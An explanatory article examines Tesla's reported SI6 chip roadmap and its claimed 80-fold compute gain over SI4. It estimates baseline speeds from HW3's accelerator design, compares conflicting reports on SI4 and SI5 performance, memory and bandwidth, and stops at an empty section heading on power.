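# Tesla's SI6 chip and its promised eighty-fold gain in compute

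## What the November 2026 roadmap says

SI6 is the sixth generation of the chips that Tesla, the American electric carmaker, designs to run neural networks. These programs learn from examples and can, for example, turn a car's camera images into steering and braking. The cars Tesla sells today use the fourth generation, SI4. SI5 exists as samples, and SI6 is still only a design. Tesla previously called the three chips AI4, AI5 and AI6, and the first two were also called HW4 and HW5.

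The claim that SI6 will have 80 times the compute performance of SI4, meaning 80 times as much arithmetic per second, comes from a roadmap slide. Anton Shilov reported it on 6 November 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*, which credits the image to Tesla. The same roadmap gives SI6 nine times the memory of SI4, according to two retellings of the report, 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) in Chinese and ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) in Russian. Memory here means the amount of data a chip can hold ready for use while it computes. One passage in the 快科技 article has eight times instead of nine, but its figure of 144 GB for SI6 fits only nine.

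The roadmap covers four chips. SI4, SI5 and SI6 form one line, and Dojo 3 (D3) is a separate design for data centres. The table combines the accounts from 快科技 and ServerNews.

| Chip | Purpose | Performance against SI4 | Memory against SI4 | Manufacture | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI4 | Running networks | Baseline | Baseline | Samsung, 7 nm class (5 nm on the slide, in error) | Conventional, one piece of silicon |
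| SI5 | Running networks | 40 times | 6 times | TSMC at 3 nm, Samsung at 2 nm | Multi-chip module |
| SI6 | Running networks | 80 times | 9 times | Samsung, 2 nm class | Multi-chip module |
| Dojo 3 | Training networks | Not given | Not given | Not given | Several pieces of silicon with stacked memory |

Tesla disclosed little about Dojo 3, and ServerNews found no computing power, memory size, manufacturing process or date for it. ServerNews reports that Tesla will optimise the chip for the room it takes up, for training and for scaling, and that the chip also seems meant for use in outer space. ServerNews may have read the single English word "space" in two ways, though the Tom's Hardware headline plainly describes the chip as going into orbit or beyond.

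The omissions matter more for SI6 because its headline figure is a ratio, which can't be converted into a speed without a baseline. The accounts of the slide don't give SI6's speed in operations per second, its number format, its power consumption or the workload it is supposed to run 80 times as fast. Tesla uses SI4 as the baseline for later generations, but 快科技 notes that the company has never officially disclosed that chip's absolute speed, memory or power draw. Tom's Hardware made its own estimate for SI6, a wide range of 17,280 to 46,080 trillion operations per second.

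### Origin of the slide

It is unclear who presented the slide, where, or when. Tom's Hardware embedded an X post that mentions "this latest presentation", and 快科技 also refers to a recent presentation. Neither 快科技 nor ServerNews identifies a speaker, venue or date, and nor does coverage from the following weeks.

The reports also differ in how firmly they attribute the slide to Tesla. Tom's Hardware writes that Tesla "has disclosed" the roadmap. 快科技's version of the same article refers to the alleged Tesla slide in a parenthesis, which points out that the slide places SI4 at 5 nanometres, whereas Samsung makes the chip with a 7-nanometre-class process. (The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation; a lower one is newer.) This mistake is weak evidence that somebody outside Tesla drew the slide. Tesla should know how a chip already in its cars is made, but people who prepare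 slides do get such things wrong.

The multiples are a better check, because most of them match what Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said elsewhere. 박 (2026), in *"메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, reported that Musk had cut the planned memory of SI6 from 216 GB to 144 GB because of high prices, and that SI5 had gone from 144 GB to 72 GB and back up to 96 GB. If one SI4 chip has 16 GB, as 快科技 supposes, the revised figures are exactly nine times that for SI6 and six times for SI5, whereas the older plan for SI6 would have given thirteen and a half. Whoever made the slide therefore worked from the revised plan.

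The slide's performance figure also matches Musk's statements. When he showed one of the first SI5 samples, he said it could be up to 40 times as fast as SI4 in certain scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. He had also said that SI6 would double SI5's performance, as IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026) noted in June, which brings the gain over SI4 to 80 times. An outsider could have done the same calculation, so the match doesn't prove that Tesla produced the slide. But it makes it likely that the slide reflects what Musk is promising, so the figure of 80 would still have support if someone else made the slide. Musk's statements are also forecasts, so the match is not evidence of how the chip will perform.

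The roadmap is also simpler than Tesla's actual plans. Accounts of it leave out a revised SI4, which Musk calls AI4.5, and a later revision of SI6 that he mentioned in the spring of 2026. In November Musk was still adjusting AI4.5, cutting its memory from 32 GB to 24 GB, as 박 reported. By early December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had decided to abandon AI4.5.

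### From AI to SI

SI stands for "super intelligence". President Trump wants this term to replace "artificial intelligence", and a US executive order of October 2026 dealt with it. The X user whose post Tom's Hardware embedded recalled that the chips used to be called AI4, AI5 and AI6, and linked the new names to Trump's wish. Tom's Hardware adds that Musk had recently confirmed that SpaceXAI, his artificial intelligence business, will become SpaceXSI for the same reason.

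Musk has not used the new chip names consistently. About two weeks after the slide appeared, someone asked him on X when SI5 would reach new cars. He answered that it was going to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that "Cars will remain at AI4". *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply in full. On 3 December he spoke at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting near Austin, Texas. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) reports that he talked there about AI4, AI5 and possible successors AI6 and AI7. The X post is firmer evidence because it is in his own words, and reporters sometimes substitute familiar names for the ones a speaker used. He did use the term "superintelligence" at the meeting. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), he told shareholders that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path to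 a good future that he could foresee, though the article still calls the chips AI4 and AI5.

The new name does not describe what the chips can do. In writing on artificial intelligence, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. SI4 does arithmetic for whatever network Tesla loads onto it, and it was already doing so in Tesla's cars under its two earlier names. Tesla renamed the chip without changing its circuits. SI6's name likewise comes from the numbering and Tesla's choice of words, not from any test.

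### Basic terms

Tesla's Dojo chips are for training neural networks, and its SI chips are for inference. In training, computers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it on large amounts of data and correcting its errors, as when a data centre uses millions of recorded drives to improve Tesla's driving software. Inference is the use of the finished network, as when a car applies that software to the junction in front of it. Training takes more memory and more traffic between chips, since the computer has to keep intermediate results to work out the corrections, and this helps to explain why Dojo 3 has a different design from the SI chips. Dojo 3's ancestor, D1, joined 25 processors on a single wafer with 11 GB of very fast on-chip memory, according to ServerNews, while Dojo 3 will have stacks of separate memory chips in the same package.

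Engineers usually state the speed of an inference chip in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, where an operation is one addition or one multiplication. A chip with 10,000 circuits that each do one multiplication and one addition a billion times a second has a speed of 20 TOPS, and 1,000 TOPS make one POPS. The figure is a theoretical peak, reached only when every circuit is busy at every tick of the clock. That seldom happens, because circuits often wait for data from memory.

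A TOPS figure also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and four bits only 16. Coarser numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so the same silicon can process more of them per second. For example, Rubin, an Nvidia data-centre chip that 快科技 cites for comparison, has a peak inference speed of 50 POPS (50 thousand trillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers and 17.5 POPS with 8-bit ones. The upper estimate for SI6, 46.08 POPS, would be slightly below Rubin's speed if it referred to 4-bit numbers, and more than two and a half times Rubin's speed if it referred to 8-bit numbers. The roadmap omits the format, among other details, so nobody outside Tesla can tell which comparison is right.

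Published figures can also be confusing because the computer in a Tesla car is a board with two identical chips, and some figures refer to one chip while others refer to the board. HW3, the 2019 generation that came before SI4, is listed at 72 TOPS in 快科技, which counts one chip, and at 144 TOPS in IT之家, which counts both. SI4 likewise has 16 GB of memory in one account and 32 GB in the other. Any multiple against the board is half the multiple against a single chip. IT之家 reports that SI5 has five times the computing power of two SI4 chips, which is the same claim as Faisal's report from Tesla's third-quarter earnings call that one SI5 has about ten times the computing power of its predecessor. The roadmap's factor of nine for memory must refer to a single SI4 chip, because 144 GB is only four and a half times the 32 GB on the board.

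A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, but that length no longer matches any one dimension on the chip, and one manufacturer's "2 nm" may differ from another's. In general, a newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. SI4 belongs to the 7 nm class. SI5 will come in two versions, one made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at 3 nm and one by Samsung at 2 nm, and SI6 belongs to the 2 nm class. The error on the slide therefore makes the technological gap between SI4 and SI6 look smaller than it is.

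Tape-out is when designers send a finished chip design to the factory for its first samples. SI5 reached tape-out in April 2026, according to Faisal, and Musk congratulated the design team on X and showed a picture of a sample. A chip with two manufacturers needs two tape-outs because each factory has its own design rules. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reported Samsung's tape-out in July, some months after TSMC's.

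Volume production, meaning manufacture in the quantities that products require, usually begins a year or more after tape-out. In the meantime, engineers test samples and correct faults, and the factory works to raise the share of chips that function. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Musk told shareholders in December to expect volume production of SI5 around the second quarter of 2027. That would be twelve to fourteen months after the April tape-out. In June, IT之家 had given the second half of 2027. SI6 was at an earlier stage then, with Musk still posting about its design review, and 快科技 does not expect the chip before 2029.

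## The baseline: how fast SI4 is

Tesla has never published SI4's speed, so estimates usually start from the previous chip, HW3, which Tesla's engineers described in detail. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented it in August 2019 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design. They and some colleagues then described it in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self Driving Computer* (Talpes, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2020), a paper in the magazine IEEE Micro.

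### HW3's peak speed

HW3 has twelve general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor and two neural-network accelerators, which are blocks of circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks. That arithmetic is very repetitive. In the example network that Bannon and colleagues showed, 99.7% of the operations were multiply-accumulates, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each accelerator therefore has a 96-by-96 grid of units that can each do one multiply-accumulate per clock tick.

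A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the peak works out like this:

- One accelerator has 96 × 96 = 9,216 units, which do 18,432 operations per tick. At 2 billion ticks per second (2 GHz), that makes 36.86 TOPS.
- One chip has two accelerators and reaches 73.7 TOPS.
- One car computer has two chips and reaches 147.5 TOPS.

WikiChip, an online reference work on processors, arrives at the same figures for the accelerator and the chip. Only the clock speed needs checking, because Tesla's slides call the accelerator a "2Ghz+ Design". According to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, the accelerator can run faster than 2 GHz, but Tesla bases all its numbers on 2 GHz. The slides' figure of 36.8 TOPS per accelerator also fits only a 2 GHz clock. The slides show that HW3 multiplies 8-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers, while the number format for SI6 is missing.

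The familiar figures of 72 TOPS for the chip and 144 for the computer are slightly lower. *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) recorded both 36.8 TOPS per accelerator and 72 TOPS for the whole chip during the same talk, although twice 36.8 is 73.6. Tesla seems to have dropped the fraction before doubling, since *Tesla’s In-House SoC Is Built On 14nm, Has A 260mm² Area* (Zafar) reported 36 TOPS per accelerator and 72 for two from Tesla's investor event four months earlier. Tesla may instead have counted in steps of 1,024, as engineers do with memory sizes, which gives exactly 36. The gap is only 2.4%, too small to matter here. MIT Technology Review made a larger error by giving the chip's speed as 36 trillion operations per second, which is the speed of one of its two accelerators.

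Even the correct peak overstates the compute a car gets. Tesla's engineers aimed to keep the accelerators about 80% busy, which would give 59 TOPS of actual work per chip, above their target of 50. The second chip is there for redundancy, so to the extent that both chips process the same scene, the computer's total of 144 TOPS includes the same work twice.

### The 2019 dispute with Nvidia

Tesla and Nvidia also disagreed about how HW3's speed compared with that of Nvidia's products. At the investor event in April 2019, Tesla compared its 144 TOPS computer with Nvidia's Xavier car processor, which it put at 21 TOPS. Those figures made Tesla's computer almost seven times as fast. Nvidia objected within days. Csongor wrote in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* that Xavier delivers 30 TOPS, which reduces the multiple to 4.8. He also argued that Tesla had picked the wrong product,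 because a system with a single Xavier is for driver assistance, while Nvidia's computer for full self-driving was the 320 TOPS DRIVE AGX Pegasus. Tesla's computer had 0.45 times the speed of Pegasus.

Other comparisons give different results. One Tesla chip had 2.4 times the compute of one Xavier. Pegasus contains two Xaviers and two graphics chips, which average 80 TOPS each, so one Tesla chip had about 10% less compute than the average Pegasus processor.

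Csongor was right that a two-chip computer should not be compared with a single chip, and right about Xavier's speed if Nvidia's specification is accurate. His preferred comparison favours Nvidia in turn, because it leaves out power consumption. Neither company's ratio measured speed per watt. Tesla had designed its computer to draw less than 100 watts, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company was confident its chip could process sensor data quickly without draining the car's battery.

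### Estimates of SI4's speed

There is no conference talk on SI4 to work from. The widest estimate rests on Musk's remark that SI4 was three to eight times as powerful as HW3. 快科技 multiplies HW3's 72 TOPS per chip by three and by eight to get 216 to 576 TOPS per SI4 chip. Both generations have two chips per computer, so the ratio between the computers would be the same, and an SI4 computer would have 432 to 1,152 TOPS.

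IT之家 instead gives a single speed at launch, about 500 TOPS, with 32 GB of memory, and compares it with 144 TOPS for HW3. The 144 TOPS and the 32 GB are both for the two-chip computer, so the 500 TOPS probably is too. That would make 250 TOPS per chip, or three and a half times the speed of an HW3 chip.

One report suggests the opposite. 凤凰网's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) estimates SI4's total at 300 to 500 TOPS, or about five times HW3. Five times 72 is 360, which is within that range, but five times 144 is 720, which is well above it. The article also lists the processor cores and accelerators of one chip just before the estimate. The estimate may therefore be for one chip, or it may combine figures from different places whose units weren't checked. Musk's range of three to eight times HW3 fits both 250 and 500 TOPS per chip, so it doesn't settle the question.

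A stricter test is to calculate SI4's speed from its hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on the chip industry, says SI4 has three accelerators, up from two in HW3, each with the same 96 by 96 grid and running at 2.2 GHz. The calculation used for HW3 then gives 40.6 TOPS per accelerator, 121.65 per chip and 243 for the two-chip computer. That is only 1.65 times HW3's speed, because SI4 has 50% more accelerators and a 10% faster clock. It is well below Musk's lower bound and half the speed that IT之家 reports.

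| Basis of the estimate | One SI4 chip (TOPS) | Two-chip computer (TOPS) | Multiple of HW3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, from the accelerators and clock | 122 | 243 | 1.65 |
| IT之家, if 500 TOPS is the computer | 250 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 凤凰网, if 300 to 500 TOPS is one chip | 300–500 | 600–1,000 | 4.2–6.9 |
| Musk's range, as worked out by 快科技 | 216–576 | 432–1,152 | 3–8 |

The number of accelerators and the clock speed seem reliable. 凤凰网 also reports three accelerators at up to 2.2 GHz, and IT之家 counted six on the two-chip board in November. The size of the grid is less certain, because these two reports don't give it and SemiAnalysis's figure is identical to HW3's. If Tesla had doubled the number of units in each grid, one chip would reach 243 TOPS and the computer 487, close to the 500 that IT之家 reports. The same grid could also reach that speed with 4-bit numbers, if the circuits process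 them twice as fast as 8-bit ones. IT之家 doesn't state the number format for its 500 TOPS, so the figure may not be comparable with HW3's 144.

A speed of 500 TOPS for one chip is much harder to reconcile with the hardware, because each accelerator would have to do about four times as much per tick as SemiAnalysis describes. For 8-bit arithmetic on the hardware as described, the best-supported figure is about 120 TOPS per chip, and 250 is the most plausible reading of the commonly quoted number. The top of Musk's range, 576 TOPS, has no support in the descriptions of the hardware. The highest of these figures is almost five times the lowest, and any speed calculated for a later chip as a multiple of SI4's carries the same uncertainty.

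### Memory

The sources agree much more closely on memory. IT之家's November report gives about 32 GB for the whole computer. SemiAnalysis lists 16 GB for the chip, and *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) also gives about 16 GB. In both generations, each accelerator has 32 MB of SRAM, very fast memory on the chip itself, so an SI4 chip has 96 MB and an HW3 chip had 64 MB.

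Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its main memory, is less clear. SemiAnalysis describes 128 data lines that each carry 14 billion bits per second, or 224 GB per second for one chip. Electrek (2026) gives about 384 GB per second for "AI4". If that is the total for two chips, each has 192, which would fit the same 128 lines at 12 billion bits per second. Electrek adds that SI4 has more bandwidth than Nvidia's car processors Orin (about 205 GB per second) and the newer Thor (about 273). This comparison may repeat the mistake of 2019, because at 192 or 224 GB per second, one SI4 chip would be roughly level with one Orin and behind one Thor.

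Bandwidth might also explain why Musk claimed at least a threefold gain when the arithmetic units suggest a gain of only 1.65 times. HW3's main memory could deliver about 68 GB per second, based on the memory type that WikiChip lists. SI4's 224 GB per second is 3.3 times as much. A network limited mainly by memory bandwidth would speed up by about that factor, regardless of the number of multipliers. A claim of about threefold would be accurate for such a network, though Musk may have had something else in mind.

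Electrek sees memory capacity as SI4's weak point, since Orin has 64 GB. In April 2026 Tesla was planning an "AI4 Plus" with 64 GB in the computer instead of 32. This was apparently the revision Musk calls AI4.5, which he has since reportedly abandoned. Electrek took the plan as a sign that Tesla's engineers found the existing memory tight, and noted that growing neural networks had already made HW3 obsolete. The inference is reasonable, though engineers also add memory for software they haven't written yet.

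### Software on the same chip

SI4's useful speed has changed a good deal since Tesla began installing the chip, though its circuits have not. After Tesla's shareholder meeting in mid-2024, Singh reported in *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0* that SI4 was still running the software of its predecessor, HW3, in an emulation mode, so drivers got little benefit from the newer hardware. Tesla later wrote versions of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), specifically for SI4, starting with version 13.

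At the shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk said that the driving software on SI4 was about ten times as efficient as at the start of 2025. IT之家 reports that he had often thought the chip had reached its limit, but that each time the engineers doubled its performance again. He attributed the gains to training, saying that the more computing power Tesla uses to train a network, the more efficiently the network runs in the car.

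The latest version of the software, FSD v15, fits this account but is probably not separate evidence for it. 凤凰网 reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said its network had grown from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion, and it still runs on SI4. A chip that can run a network ten times as large in the same time has become ten times as efficient by one measure, so Musk and Elluswamy may be describing the same gain. Neither figure comes with a definition of efficiency or a published test.

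The factor of ten could come from keeping the accelerators busier or from changing the networks. If the accelerators were already 80% busy, as Tesla intended for HW3, keeping them fully busy would increase their output by only a quarter. Most of the gain must then come from the networks, which may use lower-precision numbers or only some of their parameters for each camera image. If the earlier software left SI4 idle most of the time, better scheduling could account for much more. Musk's explanation covers only part of this, because longer training can make a network drive better for the same amount of arithmetic but doesn't by itself make a larger network run faster.

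If Tesla compares a new chip with SI4 by how fast each runs driving software, the multiple will depend on which version SI4 runs. If Musk's figure for the gain is right, the multiple would be ten times larger with SI4 running the software of early 2025 than with it running the software of December 2026. A multiple of peak arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because software can't change the number of multipliers or the clock speed.

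Reality View, a feature of FSD v15 that shows the driver a generated video of the car's surroundings from above, also gives some idea of what SI4 can do. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, says the model behind it has 1 billion parameters, and DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* gives a rate of 36 images per second. According to Musk, it needs half of one accelerator, a twelfth of what the computer has. On SemiAnalysis's figures, half an accelerator can do about 560 billion operations in the time available for one image, enough to use every parameter some 280 times. That is plausible for a model that applies the same parameters to many patches of a picture. The feature is therefore compatible with the lowest estimate of SI4's speed, but it doesn't rule out the higher ones.

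For the 10-billion-parameter driving network, memory speed may matter more than arithmetic. At 8 bits per parameter, the network takes up 10 GB. That fits in one chip's 16 GB of memory but is about a hundred times the size of its SRAM, so the chip would have to fetch nearly all of it from main memory for each pass. At 224 GB per second, that takes 45 milliseconds and limits the chip to about 22 passes per second. Tesla could raise the limit by splitting the network between the two chips, storing parameters in 4 bits, or skipping some of them. Without such measures, extra TOPS would make the network faster only if it used each parameter more than about 270 times per pass. With fewer uses, the accelerators would wait for data, and only faster memory would help.

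## SI5 and the factor of forty

The roadmap's factor of 80 for SI6 probably comes from doubling the factor of 40 that Musk has given for SI5 since 2025. By his account, SI5 should do about 8 times as much arithmetic per second as SI4, and circuits better suited to Tesla's networks should make that arithmetic about 5 times as productive. Only the factor of 8 is a gain in raw compute, the peak rate measured in TOPS.

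### Musk's wording

According to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk said on the 22 October 2025 call that SI5 would be "40 times better" than SI4 "by some metrics", which he didn't name. He attributed the gain to Tesla's detailed knowledge of its own software and hardware, which he said lets its designers build circuits for the operations that run badly on SI4. Later in the call he repeated the claim with the same qualification, then lowered it: "Let's just say safely, it's a 10x improvement." Near the end he again spoke of ten times the capability.

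Reports soon dropped the limit. The Tom's Hardware headline *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant* omits it, and accounts of the November 2026 roadmap present a 40-fold gain in performance without qualification. The transcript suggests that Musk expected a gain of about tenfold in general and 40-fold only in the most favourable cases.

### The factor of five

According to 快科技, Musk broke the factor of 40 into an eightfold gain from a denser manufacturing process and more arithmetic units, and a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. The brokerage platform Longport also reported 40 times the performance and 8 times the computing power in its summary of a talk Musk gave for the All-In podcast before the October call. The factor of 5 is harder to pin down because it depends on how badly SI4 handles a particular job.

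Musk's example in the talk was softmax, an operation that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Many modern networks use it to set how strongly each part of their input influences the other parts. For each score s, the chip computes e^s and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

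A multiply-accumulate unit can't directly compute the exponentials and division in softmax, so SI4 has to build it from simpler instructions, which takes about 40 steps according to Longport. SI5 has circuits for softmax and needs only a few steps. Softmax can cause a long delay even if it makes up a small share of a network's operations, because thousands of units work on the multiply-accumulates at once and far fewer circuits can work on softmax.

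If SI5 needs four steps where SI4 needs 40, softmax becomes ten times as fast on top of the general eightfold gain. The whole network gains less, since the rest of its work doesn't benefit. Suppose SI4 spends a share p of its time on operations it handles badly, and new circuits make those k times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the extra gain for the whole network is then 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k). The table applies this formula with k = 10.

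| Share of SI4's time spent on badly handled operations | Extra gain from new circuits | Total gain with 8 times the raw compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 15 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 29 |
| 89% | 5.0 | 40 |

A factor of 5 thus requires SI4 to spend almost nine-tenths of its time on such operations. Even if the new circuits took no time, the share would have to be 80%. Such a share is plausible for a single layer of a network that uses softmax heavily, but much less so for all of Tesla's driving software. A share of 20% seems more ordinary and would bring the total to the "safe" tenfold gain that Musk mentioned on the call.

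Softmax is unlikely to be the only source of the factor of 5. The fan site TeslaMagz reports that SI5 can switch between number formats as it runs a network. Layers that tolerate low precision could then use fewer bits than more sensitive layers. TeslaMagz is a weak source for technical details, but the feature is common in chips of this kind.

The comparison also dates from 2025, and Tesla has since improved the driving software on SI4. Engineers looking for wasted time may well have started with operations like softmax, and any waste they have already removed from SI4 can't count again as a gain for SI5.

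### What Tesla removed

Tesla also simplified the chip. On the October call, Musk said the designers had deleted the graphics processor (GPU), the image signal processor and a long list of other parts. A graphics processor draws images by doing many simple calculations in parallel. Musk said they dropped it because SI5 already "basically is a GPU". An image signal processor turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a picture, correcting colour and noise. Alvarez reports that SI5 does the work of both parts on its neural-network circuits. A network can learn to use raw readings, so it doesn't need a picture that looks right to a person.

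As a result, SI5 fits in half a reticle, with room left for the wiring between the memory and the accelerators. A reticle is the patterned plate through which a factory exposes a wafer to light, and it limits one piece of silicon to about 858 square millimetres. SI5 should therefore measure roughly 430 square millimetres, compared with 260 for HW3. Smaller chips are cheaper to make because more fit on a wafer and a single defect ruins less silicon.

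Musk's second reason for the deletions was that every block on a chip needs connections to other blocks. He compared these connections to highways, and designers who can't predict the traffic have to make all of them wide. Nvidia faces this problem because it serves many customers with different needs, while Tesla only has to meet its own.

The drawback is that Tesla has to guess which operations its future networks will use. It built HW3 around multiply-accumulates, and SI4, which kept much the same accelerators, now runs softmax poorly. Tesla designed the circuits behind the factor of 5 for the networks it was planning around 2025, and they will help less if those networks change.

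Tom's Hardware describes the sample that Musk showed in April 2026 as one processor on an organic base, surrounded by 12 memory packages from the Korean manufacturer SK hynix. The roadmap lists SI5 as a multi-chip module. Judging by the photograph of the sample, this may only mean that the processor and its memory share a module, rather than that Tesla has split the processor into several pieces.

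### Competing multiples

Other figures for SI5 range from 5 to 50 times SI4. The highest is in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (3 December 2026), which reports that Musk expects about 10 times the raw compute, and up to 50 times the overall performance if Tesla designs the chip and its software together. He said the gain would vary by task. The lowest is in TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) and TeslaMagz, which both put SI5 at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, or five times SI4's speed.

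| Date | Source | Figure for SI5 | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the October call | Musk, in Longport | 40 times the performance, 8 times the computing power | SI4, unit not stated |
| 22 October 2025 | Musk, in AlphaStreet | 40 times "by some metrics", "safely" 10 times | One SI4 chip |
| 25 November 2025 | TrendForce | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, 5 times | SI4, unit not stated |
| 15 April 2026 | Alvarez | 8 to 10 times the raw compute | SI4, apparently one chip |
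| 15 April 2026 | Musk, in Alvarez | About 5 times the useful compute | Two-chip SI4 computer |
| November 2026 | Roadmap slide, in 快科技 | 40 times the performance | SI4, unit not stated |
| 23 November 2026 | Musk, in Faisal | About 12 times as powerful | SI4, unit not stated |
| 3 December 2026 | Musk, in EconoTimes | About 10 times the raw compute, up to 50 times overall | SI4, unit not stated |
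| 6 December 2026 | IT之家, on the shareholder meeting | 5 times the computing power | Two SI4 chips |

Most of the disagreement comes from the units, since the two entries measured against a two-chip computer both work out to a tenfold gain per chip. The TOPS range is also consistent with this if an SI4 computer has 500 TOPS, as IT之家 reports. Each SI4 chip then has 250 TOPS, and 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS is 8 to 10 times that. TrendForce's fivefold figure is therefore correct only relative to the two-chip computer.

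This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody may have calculated the TOPS range by multiplying 250 by 8 and by 10. TeslaMagz connects the range with the October call, but Musk gave no speed in TOPS when he discussed SI5 there. TrendForce reports the range next to one of Musk's posts on X but doesn't quote him giving it. If one SI4 chip has about 122 TOPS, as SemiAnalysis's description implies, 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS would be 16 to 20 times as fast. In that case the SI4 and SI5 figures probably refer to different number formats.

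Both 40 and 50 are a gain in raw compute multiplied by 5. The gain is 8 times in the first figure and 10 times in the second, so Musk seems to have raised his estimate of it or rounded it up. Faisal and IT之家 both attribute the multiple of 12 to Musk as well, but it is harder to explain because neither says when he gave it or what he was comparing.

The word "useful" in Alvarez's report matters more than these differences. Musk apparently said that SI5 has five times the *useful* compute of a two-chip SI4 computer. If "useful" already includes the benefit of better circuits, the whole gain per chip is 10, and no further factor of 5 applies. He may have meant the term more loosely, but this reading fits his "safe" figure on the October call. The figures of 40 and 50 would then be best cases for particular tasks.

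Neither reading supports the estimate in 快科技 of 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5. The estimate multiplies a range of 216 to 576 TOPS for SI4 by the full 40, but part of that factor comes from a softmax circuit, which adds no multipliers to the chip. A gain of 8 to 10 in raw compute would give 1,728 to 5,760 TOPS from the same SI4 range, and only about 970 to 1,220 from SemiAnalysis's description of SI4.

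### Memory

Longport and Alvarez both give the early figure for SI5's memory, nine times SI4's. One SI4 chip has 16 GB, so the original plan was 144 GB. According to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026), Musk said on X on 1 October 2026 that Tesla would halve this to 72 GB to secure enough memory for Optimus production. He expected a negligible effect on the robot because bandwidth, which he argued was more likely than capacity to limit performance, would stay the same.

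Musk dropped the 72 GB plan after about a day. According to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026), he wrote on 2 October that Tesla would use 96 GB instead, because it would otherwise be the only company to buy the lowest-density version of this memory. His explanation is consistent with the 12 packages on the April sample. The three plans, for 144, 72 and 96 GB, work out at 12, 6 and 8 GB per package, and a 6 GB part that nobody else orders could be hard to get in quantity. The roadmap and reports from late November also give 96 GB, which is six times SI4's memory. As cnBeta points out, the figure still comes from Musk's public remarks, and Tesla has not published a full specification.

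Musk's argument about capacity holds up for a network that has to react in real time. SI5 could plausibly read 900 GB per second. At that rate it can fetch 25 GB in a thirty-sixth of a second, the time Reality View has for each image on SI4. A network that used all 96 GB on every pass could run only nine times a second. More memory would still help a robot that stores several networks and uses some rarely, or one whose network needs only some of its parameters at each step. The memory maker Micron expects a humanoid robot to need about 200 GB by the end of the decade, though it has an interest in high forecasts.

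### Bandwidth

The usual estimate of SI5's bandwidth is 768 to 1,536 GB per second. Tom's Hardware calculated it from the April photograph by assuming that the 12 packages contained GDDR6 or GDDR7 graphics memory. Each such package has 32 data lines, which makes 384 in total. The lower figure is for GDDR6 and the higher for GDDR7. 快科技 repeated the estimate in November 2026.

By then Musk had named a different type, LP5, the low-power memory found in phones. The capacity is also evidence against graphics memory, whose packages hold only a few gigabytes each. Low-power packages can have 64 data lines, so 12 of them would have 768. The fast version, LPDDR5X, carries 8.5 to 9.6 billion bits per second on each line, so the 12 packages would deliver about 820 to 920 GB per second. The slower original version would deliver about 610. TeslaMagz reports that SI5 uses LPDDR5X, which would put the chip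 near the lower end of Tom's Hardware's range, though the reasoning there was different.

Alvarez reports about five times SI4's bandwidth for SI5. Estimates for one SI4 chip are 192 and 224 GB per second, so a fivefold gain would mean 960 to 1,120 GB per second. The calculation from LPDDR5X gives a slightly smaller gain, between 3.7 and 4.8 times.

If memory bandwidth limits a network's speed, SI5 would therefore run it only four or five times as fast as SI4. For Tesla's 10-billion-parameter driving network, the limit would rise from about 22 passes per second to about 90, if SI5 reads 900 GB per second. Musk's defence of the memory cut is hard to reconcile with the factor of 40. If bandwidth is the main limit on Optimus, the robot can't get close to a 40-fold gain on networks of this kind unless Tesla also stores the parameters in fewer bits or uses fewer of them at a time.

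### Power and the comparison with Nvidia

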